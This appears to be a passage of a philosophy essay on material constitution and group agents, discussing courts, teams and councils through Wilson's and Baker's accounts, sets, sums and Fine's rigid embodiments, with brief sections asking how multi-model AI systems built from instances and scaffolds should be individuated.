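# Material constitution and the boundaries of group agents, including multi-model AI systems

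## What is a group agent, and what does it mean to be made of members?

A group agent is an organised collection, such as a court, a company or a committee, that has views and aims as a body and acts on them. Philosophers disagree about how a group relates to its members. A company might simply be its staff, it might have them as parts, or it might be made of them roughly as a statue is made of clay. The same question arises for systems in which several AI models work together on one task.

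The US Supreme Court is a stock example of a group that outlasts its members. The Judiciary Act of 24 September 1789 created it under Article III of the Constitution, according to CNN's *US Supreme Court Fast Facts* (2026). It now has nine justices, and everyone who sat on it in its first decades is long dead. Justice Antonin Scalia died in February 2016, and the Senate's majority leader kept his seat open until after that year's election, as Sherman (2026) recounts in *AP’s long-time Supreme Court reporter Mark Sherman reflects on front row seat*. The next president appointed three justices. Sherman watched the Court move a long way to the right over 20 years, but he was reporting on the same court throughout, even as its members and rulings changed.

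A court can also change in size. In June 2026, five judges joined India's Supreme Court, days after the government had raised its sanctioned strength from 33 to 37, not counting the chief justice. Hindustan Times' *Five sworn in as Supreme Court judges* (2026) reports a resulting bench of 36, with one vacancy. A court can have a vacancy, but a bare collection of people cannot, so a court seems to involve something, at least seats, that the collection of its judges lacks.

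Cases like these combine three questions: whether the Court is an agent or only the justices are, what the Court is made of, and where it ends. The third covers both whether the clerks who help with opinions belong to the Court and what would have to happen for it to stop existing. Answering one question does not settle the others. A glacier has a composition and an edge without being an agent, and a person can be sure that a firm acts without knowing whether its contractors are part of it.

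### Agents and mere collections

An agent is a system that represents the world, has goals, and acts on its representations to pursue those goals. For example, someone who wants bread, believes the bakery shuts at six and sets off at half past five is an agent. The definition does not require a brain or a single body, so it leaves open whether an organised collection could satisfy it. A group agent is an organised collection that satisfies this definition. The collection itself must have the representations and goals, and it is not enough for each member to have some.

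The Supreme Court seems to be a fair candidate for a group agent. It takes in arguments, arrives at a position on what the law requires, and issues orders based on it. That position need not match what a given member thinks. In a school integration case, for example, Justice Stephen Breyer, one of the nine members, disagreed with the Court's position and rebuked the majority from the bench.

A sceptic about group agents will answer that "the Court held" is shorthand for "most of the justices voted". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* (2018) traces this dispute to the nineteenth century, when John Stuart Mill treated society as an aggregate of human minds and Émile Durkheim replied that social facts are independent of individuals and constrain what they do. More recently, Michael Bratman has analysed a group's shared intentions in terms of what its members individually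 know and intend. The shorthand reading explains a single vote well, but it has more difficulty with a company that goes on repaying a thirty-year bond after every director who approved the loan has retired, because no present member took on the commitment to repay. Whether the company is therefore an agent in addition to its members depends on what a group's organisation must achieve for the group to count as an agent, and Christian List and Philip Pettit have developed an influential theory of this.

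Organisation separates a company from all the vegans in the world. Vegans have something in common, and together they push up demand for lentils. But they have no procedure for arriving at one view, nobody with the standing to act for them, and no shared policy to revise if half of them change their minds. A vegan society with a board and a budget is organised, even if every vegan in the world joins it. Crowds fall in between. Many nineteenth-century writers treated the crowd as the model social object, but Margaret Gilbert hesitates to call crowds social at all, since many of them lack the norms and joint commitments that in her view make a group.

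### The statue and the clay

The relation between a group and its people could be identity, parthood, membership or material constitution. Identity is the relation each thing has to itself and to nothing else. Parthood is the relation of a handle to a cup, or a chapter to a book. Membership is the relation of a justice to the Court, or a player to a team. It seems at first to differ from parthood, because a justice's left hand is part of the justice but not a member of the Court. Philosophers disagree about whether members are nevertheless a kind of part. Material constitution is the relation between a thing and what it is made of, when the two occupy the same space and share the same matter but are not identical.

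That last definition relies on the assumption that two things can coincide without being identical, and the standard argument for this concerns a lump of clay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Material Constitution* gives a version in which a sculptor buys some clay on Monday and names it Lump, then on Tuesday shapes it into a statue named David. The argument concludes that Lump and David are two objects, even though there seems to be only one on the table. It uses Leibniz's Law, the principle that if *a* = *b*, then whatever is true of *a* is true of *b*. It runs as follows.

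1. Lump existed on Monday.
2. David did not exist on Monday.
3. If *a* existed on Monday and *b* did not, then *a* is not *b*.
4. So David is not Lump.

A second difference between the statue and the clay is what each could survive. If the statue is squashed flat, the clay is still there but the statue is gone. By Leibniz's Law, that difference makes them two things, even if nobody ever squashes the statue. Uzquiano's *Material Constitution* adds a case in which the statue's left arm is broken off and replaced with one made of fresh clay. The statue survives, but the original lump is no longer wholly there, because part of it has come away. Replacement is the more useful case for groups, since a court gets a new member when a justice dies.

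An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Material Constitution* lists two further marks of constitution. Constitution is asymmetric, so if the clay constitutes the statue, the statue does not constitute the clay. It is also a relation of dependence, in that the statue consists in the clay and is nothing over and above it. Asymmetry rules out identity, because an asymmetric relation cannot hold between a thing and itself. But this is not a separate proof that the statue and the clay are distinct, because anyone who thinks the statue just is the clay will deny that the relation is asymmetric.

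The obvious objection is that two material things cannot be in the same place at once. Defenders of the constitution view reply that this is true of a person and a wall, which have different parts, but not of the statue and the clay, which share theirs. Sharing parts also explains why a ten-pound lump and a ten-pound statue do not weigh twenty pounds together. A harder objection is that the two seem to match particle for particle, so it is unclear why the clay could survive squashing and the statue could not. Answering that one is a statue and the other a mere lump leaves open what makes it a statue. Either the arrangement of the clay is enough, or something outside the clay is also needed, such as a sculptor's intention, and Robert Wilson distinguishes two kinds of constitution on this basis.

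The constitution view is the most common reply to the puzzle, but it has rivals. Eliminativists deny that statues or lumps exist. Michael Burke holds that the original lump does not survive being shaped. Peter Geach rejects the usual form of Leibniz's Law, and Rudolf Carnap is among those who suspect that the dispute is partly verbal. On David Lewis's theory of temporal parts, objects extend through time as well as space, and the statue David is one part of the longer-lasting Lump, much as a city street may be one segment of a state highway.

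Lewis's theory has trouble with a case that Allan Gibbard devised. An artist makes the top and bottom of a statue separately and joins them, so that the statue and a new piece of clay come into being at the same instant. Later the artist smashes both to bits. The statue and the clay have exactly the same history and differ only in what each *could* have survived. Lewis replies that "could survive being squashed" expresses different properties when said of a statue and of a lump, so Leibniz's Law does not apply and there may be only one object.

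### From clay to teams

The philosopher Kit Fine (2020) expects two questions about groups to have essentially the same answers as their counterparts about material things: how a group can replace its members and remain the same group, and how two groups can have exactly the same members. Harris (2019), in *How Individuals Constitute Group Agents*, also applies the metaphysics of objects to group agents.

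Harris's example is the Chicago Enforcers, an American football team that he says existed only from 1999 to 2001. Its members existed before and after that, so by Leibniz's Law the team was not identical to its members. His dates are slightly too wide, since according to Fun While It Lasted's *2001 Chicago Enforcers XFL Media Guide*, the new XFL announced Chicago as its first city in June 2000 and folded after a single season. The argument works on either dating. Ron Meyer, who coached the Enforcers, had already coached the Patriots and the Colts before the team existed, so he could not have been even partly identical to it then.

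One could reply that no new object came into existence. When somebody marries, an existing person acquires the property of being a spouse and may later lose it. Uzquiano raises this reply about the statue, and it fits the team at least as well. Perhaps some men who already existed acquired the property of being the Enforcers and later lost it, so that all that began in 2000 was a new phase in their lives.

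A change of members is harder to explain away. If the club had traded its running back, John Avery, in mid-season, the players would have been a different collection, but the Enforcers would still have played the following weekend with the same record. Something similar did happen before the first game, when Dick Butkus, who had been named head coach, left for a job in the league office and Meyer took over. (Whether a head coach is a member of a team or works on it from outside is itself a question about the team's boundaries.) A phase in the life of one particular collection cannot outlast that collection. The Enforcers example is therefore clearer than the Supreme Court example but proves less, because it relies only on when the team existed, not on a change of members.

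Uzquiano holds that the Supreme Court is a group whose membership can change. On the main rival view, "the Supreme Court" refers at any time to whichever justices are then in office, and no further thing persists when they are replaced. *The Chief Supreme Court Justice*, a paper in the journal *Crítica*, defends the rival view by arguing that reasoning parallel to Uzquiano's would also yield a puzzle about the phrase "the Chief Supreme Court Justice". One person succeeds another in that post, but few would conclude that some third entity, the Chief Justice, persists through the change.

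The parallel is good, but it fails at a point that matters for agency. If a new chief justice rejects a doctrine that his predecessor favoured, the chief justice has not changed his mind, but if a later bench overturns a doctrine that an earlier bench adopted, we can correctly say that the Court has reversed itself. Holders of the rival view can reply that this way of speaking is not literally accurate. They must then explain why courts, lenders and treaty partners rely on it so much, and the constitution view gives a simpler explanation for a body that makes commitments and keeps them.

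The view still has to explain when people constitute a group and when they merely stand near each other. Harris proposes that they constitute a group by exhibiting the structure characteristic of groups of that kind. Structures can also change, as the Indian court's did when the government added four seats. In *Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change*, Lasagni (2024) argues that a view based on structure can allow for this, and that the social facts behind a structure limit how far it may change. However, in a July 2026 conference talk, Berrutti (2026) argued that existing constitution accounts either identify the wrong material object as the source of a group's actions or fall back on treating members as parts.

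### Systems built from several models

In AI, a model is a trained network defined by its weights, the numbers that training produces. An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context, the text and data that copy is working from. A scaffold is the prompts, code, memory and tools that surround one or more models and let them act. In a multi-model system, a scaffold joins several models or instances to work on a shared task. The principal is the person or organisation that directs the system and on whose behalf it acts.

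Suppose a firm asks such a system to fix a bug in its billing software. One instance writes a plan. Two more, running on the same weights, write the code, and an instance of another developer's model checks it. The scaffold passes messages between the instances, keeps a shared notes file and runs the tests.

It is not obvious whether each instance here is an agent, the whole is, or both. Sharing weights does not settle the question. Four instances of one model that answer four unrelated customers are more like the world's vegans than like a company, because they have much in common but do nothing together.

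It is also unclear what the system is made of. The weights existed before the job and will exist after it, as Ron Meyer did before and after the Enforcers. But unlike a lump of clay, which can be only one statue at a time, a single set of weights can run as many instances at once, in unrelated systems. That makes the instance a better candidate for membership than the model. But instances raise Gibbard's problem again. If the scaffold starts all four instances for this job and shuts them down when it is done, the system and its instances begin and end together, so an argument from dates like the one about the Enforcers can't show that they are distinct. The case for calling them distinct then rests on what would have happened if the firm had swapped the checking model for another halfway through and kept the notes, the roles and the task.

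The system's boundary is just as uncertain. The shared notes might be part of the system or a tool it uses. An employee who approves each change before it goes live might be a member or an outside check. The firm, as principal, supplies the goal the arrangement serves, but a different firm could take over the same models and scaffold and give them a different goal. Anyone who has to test the system, or answer for what it does to the billing records, needs to know which of these to count as part of it.

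## What is the difference between compositional and ampliative constitution?

Most people would agree that the liquid in a glass of water is nothing more than water molecules, but they would be slower to agree that Michelangelo's *David* is nothing more than a piece of marble. Yet we say of both that their material constitutes them. Robert Wilson (2007), in *A Puzzle about Material Constitution & How to Solve it*, asks how that can be, since if the molecules and the marble stand in the same relation to what they make up, "nothing more than" should be true of both or neither.

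The contrast does not arise because there are many molecules and only one block. If *David* were made of two pieces of marble, it would still seem to be something more than those pieces. And a chain seems to be nothing more than its material, whether we describe that material as many links or as one hunk of metal.

Wilson argues that the word "constitute" covers two relations. In compositional constitution, some state or arrangement of the constituents guarantees that the constituted thing exists, as when molecules constitute a liquid or links constitute a chain. In ampliative constitution, no arrangement of the constituents is enough, and something outside them must also be in place, as when marble constitutes a statue, DNA constitutes a gene, or a landmass constitutes an island.

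Wilson (2009), in *The Transitivity of Material Constitution*, supports the distinction by arguing that adding matter to a chunk of matter can produce a chain but cannot, in any arrangement, produce a statue, because a statue also needs a background of artistic practices and intentions. An earthquake 200,000 years ago could have produced a piece of marble with the same intrinsic properties as *David*, but it would not have been a statue because those practices did not yet exist.

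Some people will say that the earthquake would have made a statue that nobody carved. The example of an island avoids that dispute. If the sea around an island drains away, the land can stay just as it was, but there is no longer an island. One could reply that a god who arranged the sea as well as the land would make an island just by arranging matter. Wilson treats whether arranging the matter of the whole world would settle everything as a separate and difficult question. His argument depends only on the narrower claim that arranging the matter of the land does not make it an island.

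### Six conditions

Wilson lists necessary conditions for each of the two relations. In both lists, *x* is the constituent or constituents, *y* is the thing that *x* constitutes, and the conditions apply over some period of time.

Both relations require Coincidence and Distinctness. Coincidence holds when *x* is completely material in itself and *x* and *y* occupy exactly the same space and share exactly the same matter. Two roads that cross share only some of their matter, so neither constitutes the other. Distinctness holds when *x* could exist without anything of *y*'s type coinciding with it, even partly. For instance, the molecules that constitute a liquid could freeze, and then there would be no liquid. Because Distinctness concerns what could happen, it holds even for a statue and a piece of marble that begin and end together, as in Gibbard's case. Someone who thinks, like David Lewis,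 that there is one object there under two descriptions would not accept this. Wilson assumes the constitution view and does not defend it against its rivals.

Compositional constitution adds two conditions. Intrinsic Necessitation requires that *x* be in some internal state or arrangement that by itself necessitates the existence of *y*. Constituent Necessitation requires that whenever *y* exists, something of *x*'s type coincides with it at least partly. Partial coincidence is enough because water can contain a little coffee, and a human body can contain a metal hip.

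The phrase "the liquid in this glass" could be confusing here because it mentions a glass, which is not an arrangement of water molecules. It is best to read "in this glass" as identifying which liquid we mean. The same liquid would exist if someone poured it into a jug, so its existence does not depend on the glass.

The two extra conditions for ampliative constitution are Extrinsic Necessitation and the Relational/Intrinsic Constraint. Extrinsic Necessitation requires *x* to be in outside circumstances that necessitate the existence of *y*. For a statue, these include recognised artistic means and intentions, and perhaps an audience. The Relational/Intrinsic Constraint requires *y* to be relationally individuated and *x* to be intrinsically individuated. A thing is relationally individuated if what makes it the thing it is depends partly on its relations to things outside it, and intrinsically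 individuated if this depends only on what lies within its boundary.

The constraint is meant to answer the objection, familiar from the example of marriage, that a statue is just a piece of marble in surroundings that favour statues. Wilson replies that a statue's relation to those surroundings is part of what a statue is, but not part of what a piece of marble is. If so, the two differ in nature and are not simply one object in a special setting.

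Wilson discusses the liquid and the statue in some detail but mentions a city council only as an example, so the last column below extends his conditions to the council.

| Condition | Liquid, from water molecules | *David*, from a piece of marble | City council, from its councillors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coincidence | Holds | Holds | Doubtful: a council may have no clear location |
| Distinctness | Holds: the molecules could freeze | Holds: the marble could exist in a world without art | Holds: the same people could live in a town with no council |
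| Intrinsic Necessitation | Holds: some arrangement of the molecules guarantees a liquid | Fails: an exact natural copy would not be a statue | Fails: no way of seating people makes them a council |
| Constituent Necessitation | Holds: no such liquid without water molecules | Not required | Not required: a council might briefly have every seat vacant |
| Extrinsic Necessitation | Not required | Holds: artistic practices and intentions | Holds: local government law, an election, public acceptance |
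| Relational/Intrinsic Constraint | Fails: both are intrinsically individuated | Holds | The council is relationally individuated, but so, for Wilson, are persons |

Some examples are harder to classify. Wilson says that artefacts, such as a hammer, typically owe their identity to an intended or ascribed function. A chain is also an artefact, so one would expect him to classify it with the hammer, but it is his standard case of compositional constitution. He could reply that interlocking metal loops are a chain whatever anyone wants them for. A critic could then say the same of a hammer-shaped lump of metal, or of the earthquake's marble.

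Wilson also allows that the same sentence can express either relation. Someone who denies that *David* owes its grace to magic might say that it is nothing more than marble, and Wilson thinks this speaker has the compositional relation in mind. He adds that the thought does not strictly capture what a statue is, though it lets the conversation continue. In *Material Constitution and the Many-Many Problem* (2008), he notes that we talk about tables, computers and lakes in both ways. Our reactions to single sentences are therefore weak evidence about which relation holds. A better test is to keep the constituents as they are, change the surroundings, and ask whether the thing still exists. Draining the sea is a clearer case than removing the art world.

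### Order, chains and arrangements

Compositional constitution is asymmetric, and Wilson's conditions explain why. If the liquid also constituted the molecules, then by Distinctness it could exist without anything of the molecules' type coinciding with it. But the molecules constitute the liquid, so Constituent Necessitation rules that out. Nothing can constitute itself either, because a thing cannot exist without coinciding with something of its own type, namely itself.

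The relation is also transitive. Physical particles constitute metal links, and the links constitute a chain, so the particles constitute the chain. If arranging the particles in a certain way guarantees the links, and arranging the links in a certain way guarantees the chain, then some arrangement of the particles guarantees the chain. The particles could also exist without forming links, and then there would be no chain.

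It is tempting to add that a chain is made of links *and* their arrangement. Wilson's conditions forbid this for compositional constitution. Let *M* stand for the existence of the water molecules, *A* for their being arranged in a way that guarantees a liquid, and *L* for the existence of the liquid. Write □ for "necessarily" and ◇ for "possibly". Intrinsic Necessitation then gives

□(*A* → *L*).

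If the arrangement were itself a constituent, Distinctness would require that it could exist without the liquid:

◇(*A* and not *L*).

These contradict each other. No such contradiction arises for the molecules, because they can exist in other arrangements, so ◇(*M* and not *L*) is true. An arrangement is a way for the constituents to be, and adding it to the list of constituents counts it twice.

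With ampliative constitution, Distinctness holds even when the arrangement of the particles is included, because particles arranged exactly as they are in *David* could still exist in a world without statues. Wilson therefore accepts "particles arranged just so" as an ampliative constituent of the statue. Similarly, an account of a council's constituents could fully describe who sits where and who talks to whom and still not guarantee that there is a council.

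Ampliative constitution does not form chains. A statue in the middle of a chain would have to be relationally individuated, because marble constitutes it, and intrinsically individuated, because it constitutes something further, but it cannot be both. Wilson concludes that either the relation is not transitive or the rule for transitivity never applies to it. In logic, a relation that never has two steps in a row counts as transitive, but only because no case could break the rule.

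Wilson thinks that people who conclude that particles constitute *David*, because particles constitute the marble and the marble constitutes *David*, often switch between two meanings of "constitute". Wilson compares this to an argument about three men. Tall Slim is 180 cm tall and weighs 60 kg, Bulky is 160 cm and 100 kg, and Beanstalk is 200 cm and 80 kg. Tall Slim is bigger than Bulky in height, and Bulky is bigger than Beanstalk in weight, but Tall Slim is not bigger than Beanstalk in either. The conclusion about *David* can still be reached, because if *y* ampliatively constitutes *x*, and some *z*s compositionally constitute *y*, then the *z*s ampliatively constitute *x*. In practice, then, there can be many compositional steps up from the particles but at most one ampliative step, at the top.

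### Baker's account

Wilson developed his account in response to the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, whose book *Persons and Bodies* (2000) gave the most detailed theory of constitution then available. Baker holds that a body constitutes a person without being identical to that person. She takes a person to be a being with a strong first-person perspective, meaning that it has a point of view and can think of itself as having one.

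Wilson (2005), in *Persons, Social Agency, and Constitution*, reduces Baker's definition to four conditions, and a dollar bill shows how they work.

1. The bill and a piece of paper occupy the same place.
2. The paper is in circumstances favourable to dollar bills. There is a currency, people buy and sell with it, and the right authority issued this note.
3. Any such piece of paper in those circumstances has a dollar bill in the same place.
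4. The paper could exist without the bill.

Jansen (2009), in *Unity and Constitution of Social Entities*, illustrates the last condition with a government that abolishes the dollar just after the printing press has run, so that the printed paper exists but never becomes money.

Baker's "favourable circumstances" play the same role as Wilson's Extrinsic Necessitation. But Baker applies her one relation very widely, even to a river and the water molecules in it. According to a review of her later book *The Metaphysics of Everyday Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she also applies it to granite slabs and war memorials, and to pieces of metal and traffic signs. She therefore cannot explain the contrast between the glass and the statue by appealing to different relations.

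Baker uses primary kinds in place of the Relational/Intrinsic Constraint. Each thing belongs to exactly one primary kind, which is what it most fundamentally is, and it ceases to exist if it stops belonging to that kind. Constitution holds only between things of different primary kinds. Using an anvil to hold a door open does not bring a new object, a doorstop, into existence. A world without marriage would have no husbands, but it would not contain fewer individuals for that reason. Baker's rough test for a new primary kind is whether it brings whole new classes of causal properties.

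Baker also explains how a thing and its constituent can share properties. A person has a certain weight because their body has it, and a body has a right to enter a cinema because the person has one. She calls this having a property derivatively. This gives Baker an answer to the worry about double weight, because the statue has its weight only through the marble.

Jedwab argues in *A Critique of Baker's Constitution View* that Baker's definition of constitution needs a clause about parts to avoid counterexamples. Baker first held that constitution was not transitive, but changed her mind after Dean Zimmerman showed that her own definition makes it so. Jansen explains that if a body is in the circumstances that favour a person, and that person is in the circumstances that favour some further thing, then the body is in both sets of circumstances at once, and so it constitutes the further thing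 too. Baker and Wilson differ on transitivity, which matters when the further thing is a group.

### The many-many problem

If a statue and its marble are two objects in one place, it is hard to deny that there are more. The marble that constitutes *David* also seems to constitute a work of art, a valuable object and a sculpture by Michelangelo. A single block of marble, a set of smaller chunks and an aggregate of particles also all seem to constitute *David*. A human body likewise seems to constitute a person, a living thing, a member of *Homo sapiens* and, in some cases, a prisoner. Wilson calls this the many-many problem. It arises only for people who already accept two objects, so it differs from the familiar objection that two are one too many.

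Primary kinds look like a solution. If "statue" is a primary kind and "valuable object" is not, there is only *David*, which happens to be valuable. The model for this is Adam, who drives a bus. When Adam dies, the bus driver is gone too, but Adam can quit the job and still exist. Since the bus driver depends on Adam and not the other way round, being a bus driver is just something true of Adam for a while.

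Wilson argues that nothing comparable singles out the statue. He can define one thing as essentially a statue, another as essentially a work of art and a third as essentially a work by Michelangelo, and he sees no fact about the world that favours the first definition. His case is weak for the valuable object, since *David* could lose all its value and still exist, much as Adam could lose his job. It is stronger for the work by Michelangelo, because the statue could not stop being his work. It is stronger still for islands. One stretch of land might constitute an island, a resort, a wildlife refuge, a country and a volcano, and asking which of these it essentially is seems to be a mistake unless the context supplies an answer.

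Primary kinds also raise a problem about constituents. Baker holds that strands of DNA constitute genes and pieces of cloth constitute flags. If these strands and pieces belong to primary kinds, Wilson sees no reason why an aggregate of cells should not, and then a person again has many constituents. If they do not, Baker's account no longer covers genes and flags, and perhaps not statues and persons either.

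On Wilson's account, molecules compositionally constitute cells, cells constitute bodily systems, and bodily systems constitute a body. Each is nothing more than the things that constitute it, so a long list of constituents adds little to what there is. Wilson's two relations help much less in explaining how the person, living thing and moral agent at the top of this series are related. He holds that all three are relationally individuated, so none can constitute another in either sense. He says that they merely coincide, and that a theory of constitution can explain nothing more about them. He does not claim to have fully solved the problem, which he describes in the 2008 paper as a challenge to constitution views, not a refutation.

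That is roughly half of the solution that groups need. Suppose a new law makes a city council the licensing authority for taxis. There might now be a second group agent made up of the same people, or there might be one council with an extra power. The licensing authority depends on law and convention just as the council does, so Wilson's conditions are met equally well on either description. The same doubt arises when a multi-model AI system takes on a second task.

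Yet a theory that banned groups from coinciding would be too strict. Jansen imagines four people who are at once the faculty of a philosophy department, the advisory board of a journal and a bridge club. It would be odd to call these one group under three descriptions, because the club could fold while the faculty carried on. Baker's later definition does not allow two things of the same primary kind to coincide, so it would exclude these cases if the primary kind of both the faculty and the club is "group". A good theory has to allow the club and the faculty to be two groups without automatically counting the council and the licensing authority as two.

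### People or bodies?

Wilson lists social groups among the things that ampliative constitution should cover. He says that practices and conventions individuate these groups, and that particular individuals, presumably the councillors, constitute a city council. But in the same paper he argues that persons are relationally individuated, because what someone thinks depends partly on their surroundings, and he calls relationally individuated things "ill suited to serve as material constituents". Together these claims imply that the councillors, as persons, do not constitute the council.

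One could avoid this problem by denying that persons are relationally individuated. Many philosophers who take a person to be an animal, or a being with a certain psychology, think that only facts within the person's boundary matter to individuation. The councillors could then constitute the council as the marble constitutes *David*. But if persons are intrinsically individuated, their bodies can't ampliatively constitute them, so Wilson would have to give up the claim that a person is something more than a body, which was one of the main cases he set out to explain.

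The other way is to say that the individuals are bodies, in a fairly thin sense. The sense has to be thin because Wilson is inclined to think that human animals are individuated partly by their history, and he says the same of living things and members of a species. He still counts human bodies and aggregates of cells as intrinsically individuated. On this reading, several human bodies constitute a city council, and the outside conditions include everything that makes those bodies the bodies of persons who won seats.

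This is consistent and less absurd than it sounds. Jansen objects to a similar result using the example of a bridge club whose members are Smith, Miller and Jones. Their bodies constitute the three of them, but Smith's body does not seem to constitute the club, and the club does not have Smith's weight. The point about weight is not decisive, since a chain does not have the weight of any one of its links either. Jansen also allows that the club may be sitting in a living room, and it is hard to see how it could be there except through its members' bodies.

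The reading cannot explain the part that members play. When a council debates and votes, persons do the debating and voting. Wilson himself says in 2005 that the roles in a collective agent require creatures with a first-person perspective, not just bodies. If a councillor dies in her chair, her body is still in the chamber, but the council has lost a member. The body theorist can reply that the body is no longer in the right external conditions. That gets the facts right, but it treats the most important fact about the councillor, that she was a person who could decide things, as a fact about a body's surroundings.

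The 2005 paper is more permissive. It allows a relationally individuated thing to be a constituent, provided that the relations essential to it differ from those essential to what it constitutes and do not guarantee that the latter hold. For example, corkscrews constitute bottle-openers, though both have a function. A woman, Diane, constitutes a banker because she could have existed in a world without banks, and anyone in exactly her position would be a banker. On this view, persons can also constitute a council. Wilson says that when a group of people exists and the right appointments are in place, there must also be a board of directors.

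Two years later he gives two reasons against letting one relationally individuated thing constitute another. His examples are an island that exactly fills a theme park and a living person who serves as a statue. One reason is that these pairs are "too close" for ampliative constitution, since the existence of the particular theme park seems to guarantee that there is an island. This reason does not carry over to groups. The existence of a council, for example, does not guarantee that its present members exist, because others could have won the seats.

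The other reason is that a constituent must be completely material *in itself*, whereas a person is material only because a body constitutes them. This does apply to councillors, but it is not clear why it should disqualify them. If all of a councillor's matter is in the room, it seems to make no difference to the council whether she has that matter in her own right or through her body. Dropping the words "in itself" from Coincidence, and with them the demand for intrinsically individuated constituents, would allow persons to be constituents again. But more things would then coincide, since a body would constitute a person, that person a banker, and several bankers a board. This would make the many-many problem worse. The relation might also become transitive again, as in Baker's account, and then the bodies would constitute the board along with the persons.

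Even if persons are let in, it does not follow that they coincide with the council. In 2005 Wilson doubted that boards, trade unions or families could coincide in space with anything, because they are not bounded physical objects. One could answer that a council is located wherever its members are, as a pack of cards can be scattered over a floor. Wilson instead suggested replacing spatial coincidence with agency coincidence. Two agents coincide in this sense at a given time when they perform exactly the same actions at that time. He said a lawyer can act for a company's shareholders without breaking this coincidence, so long as the act belongs to the shareholders as a body if and only if it belongs to the collection of individual shareholders. He offered this as a possibility and left a full defence for later.

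Jansen's example of the faculty and the bridge club raises a problem for agency coincidence. If each group performs precisely the same actions as the collection of their four shared members, then the two groups perform precisely the same actions as each other. But the faculty may appoint a lecturer on a day when the club does nothing. Spatial coincidence doesn't have this problem, because two groups can be in the same place and do different things. Agency coincidence could avoid the problem if it linked the faculty only to its members *acting as the faculty*. But then we would need to know what makes an action the faculty's before we could use the relation to explain what the faculty is made of.

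Of these options, the 2005 rule with ordinary coincidence fits groups best, because it lets councillors constitute a council as persons. Under this rule, the council still depends on outside conditions, but its constituents may depend on outside conditions too. Someone who prefers the strict 2007 rule can still say what matter a council is made of, but needs another relation, such as parthood or membership, to connect the council to the people who sit on it.

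## Are members parts of the group?

Even if councillors do not constitute their council, they may be parts of it. We call people "part of the team", and a team with three injured players lacks something, as a car without wheels does. But few people would say that a player's kidney is part of the team. Whether members are parts depends on what kind of whole a group is. Philosophers have proposed that a group is a set, a sum, a structure that people fill, or a whole that can change both its parts and its structure.

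All these proposals treat a group as one thing, as the vast majority of philosophers do, according to Pagano (2023). Someone in the minority could say that "the committee" refers to several people together, as "the Smiths" does. But on that view, as on the rival view of the Supreme Court, the phrase refers to different people after a member resigns, and no single thing continues to exist.

### Sets

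It would be economical to say that the Supreme Court is the set of its nine justices, because mathematics needs sets anyway and courts would not be a further kind of thing. Costigan (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Organized Groups With a Look Toward Corporate Moral Responsibility*, explains why nobody holds this view. By the axiom of Extensionality, sets *A* and *B* are identical if and only if they have the same elements:

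*A* = *B* ↔ ∀*x*(*x* ∈ *A* ↔ *x* ∈ *B*).

A set cannot change its members, so if a court were the set of its justices, replacing a retired justice would produce a different court. The view that groups are sets also rules out coextensive groups, which are distinct groups with the same members at the same time. A swim team and a water polo team with the same players would be one team, although they train for different sports and face different opponents.

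Nikk Effingham has a more elaborate version that avoids both problems. He identifies a group with a large set that records who belongs to the group at every moment in every possible world. The set amounts to a function *f* from worlds and times to sets of people, and someone is a member of the group at time *t* in world *w* just when they are in *f*(*w*, *t*). In Costigan's illustration, the Court's entry for 1789 contains John Jay and its entry for 2021 contains John Roberts. The large set never changes, but the group can still change members because the set can have different entries for different times. The two teams count as distinct because somebody could have joined one without joining the other.

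Costigan argues that a group can persist with no members. Suppose every player on a university basketball team graduates in June and the new recruits enrol in the autumn. Over the summer the team still has a coach and a place in the athletics programme, so it differs from a team that the university disbands and later revives. But in Costigan's rendering of Effingham's view, the Court's entry is the empty set whenever it has no members, and also in 1770, nineteen years before it was created. A vacant court would therefore have the same entry as one that does not exist. Effingham could repair this by leaving out the times when the group does not exist.

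No such repair makes a set able to act. Jansen points out that when four people stand in front of a philosophy department, the set of those people does not, because sets are not in space or time. A set also cannot hear a case or repay a loan. Effingham's construction is a good record of who belonged to a group and when, but it is a poor candidate for a group agent.

### Sums

A sum, or fusion, is a whole that exists as soon as its parts do, however scattered they are. The sum of nine judges is wherever the judges are and weighs what they weigh together. The main attraction of the view that a group is the sum of its members is that it makes the group a material thing, which can move and affect other things. The view also requires nothing beyond people and mereology, the theory of parts and wholes.

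Jansen's four people outside the department make up eleven sums of two or more people, and so eleven "groups", even if none of the four has ever met the others. A defender can accept this and say that only some sums are social groups. But in classical mereology, the same parts always make the same whole, so sums, like sets, have trouble with replaced members and coextensive groups. Critics such as David-Hillel Ruben concluded in the 1980s that members are not parts.

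Katherine Hawley revived the view in 2017. According to Strohmaier's *Group Membership and Parthood* (2019), her replies to objections rely on the fact that not every theory of parts includes the classical rule. If a whole can survive a change of parts, as a dog seems to, then a reading group can survive the departure of a member. If two wholes can share all their parts, then a reading group and a chess club with the same members can be distinct. Hawley does not commit to any one system of mereology. She thinks it is enough that such systems can answer the objections.

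That is a fair reply to anyone who claims that members *cannot* be parts, but it does not explain why the reading group and the chess club are two groups rather than one. Fine (2020), in *The Identity of Social Groups*, adds that no part of a mere aggregate has a special position. A company declares bankruptcy when its chief financial officer does so, but the sum of its employees does not explain why the officer's declaration counts and a driver's does not. A committee made up of several subcommittees also has an organisation that a sum of the same people lacks.

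### Structures and embodiments

Katherine Ritchie argued, also in 2013, that a group such as a court or a team is a functional structure that people have filled. Such a structure is a pattern of roles and the relations between them, and the group exists when people occupy the roles and stand in those relations. This explains how a seat on a court can outlast the judge who holds it, and why the reading group and the chess club differ, since the same people occupy different roles in each.

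But if every role must have an occupant, a court would cease to exist whenever it had a vacancy. Ritchie also held in 2013 that a group persists only as long as its members keep the relations its structure requires. Fine objects to this because companies absorb other companies and shed departments, and a revolution can change a country's whole system of government. He also imagines a society called The Inconstants, whose policy is to change its structure radically every year and which would cease to exist if it stopped changing.

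According to Fine, Ritchie dropped this requirement in *Social Structures and the Ontology of Social Groups* (2020) and allowed groups to persist through changes of structure. The revision seems right, but if neither a group's members nor its structure has to stay the same, structuralists need to explain what does.

Fine's own theory allows for that account. He thinks that material things and groups are built in the same ways, one of which is ordinary summing. Another is *rigid embodiment*, which combines some objects into a whole in which they stand in a certain relation. In a paper on groups without members, Strohmaier writes a rigid embodiment as ⟨*a*, *b*, *c*… / *R*⟩, where *a*, *b* and *c* are the objects and *R* is the relation.

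Fine's example is a married couple, John and Mary:

⟨John, Mary / *x* is married to *y*⟩.

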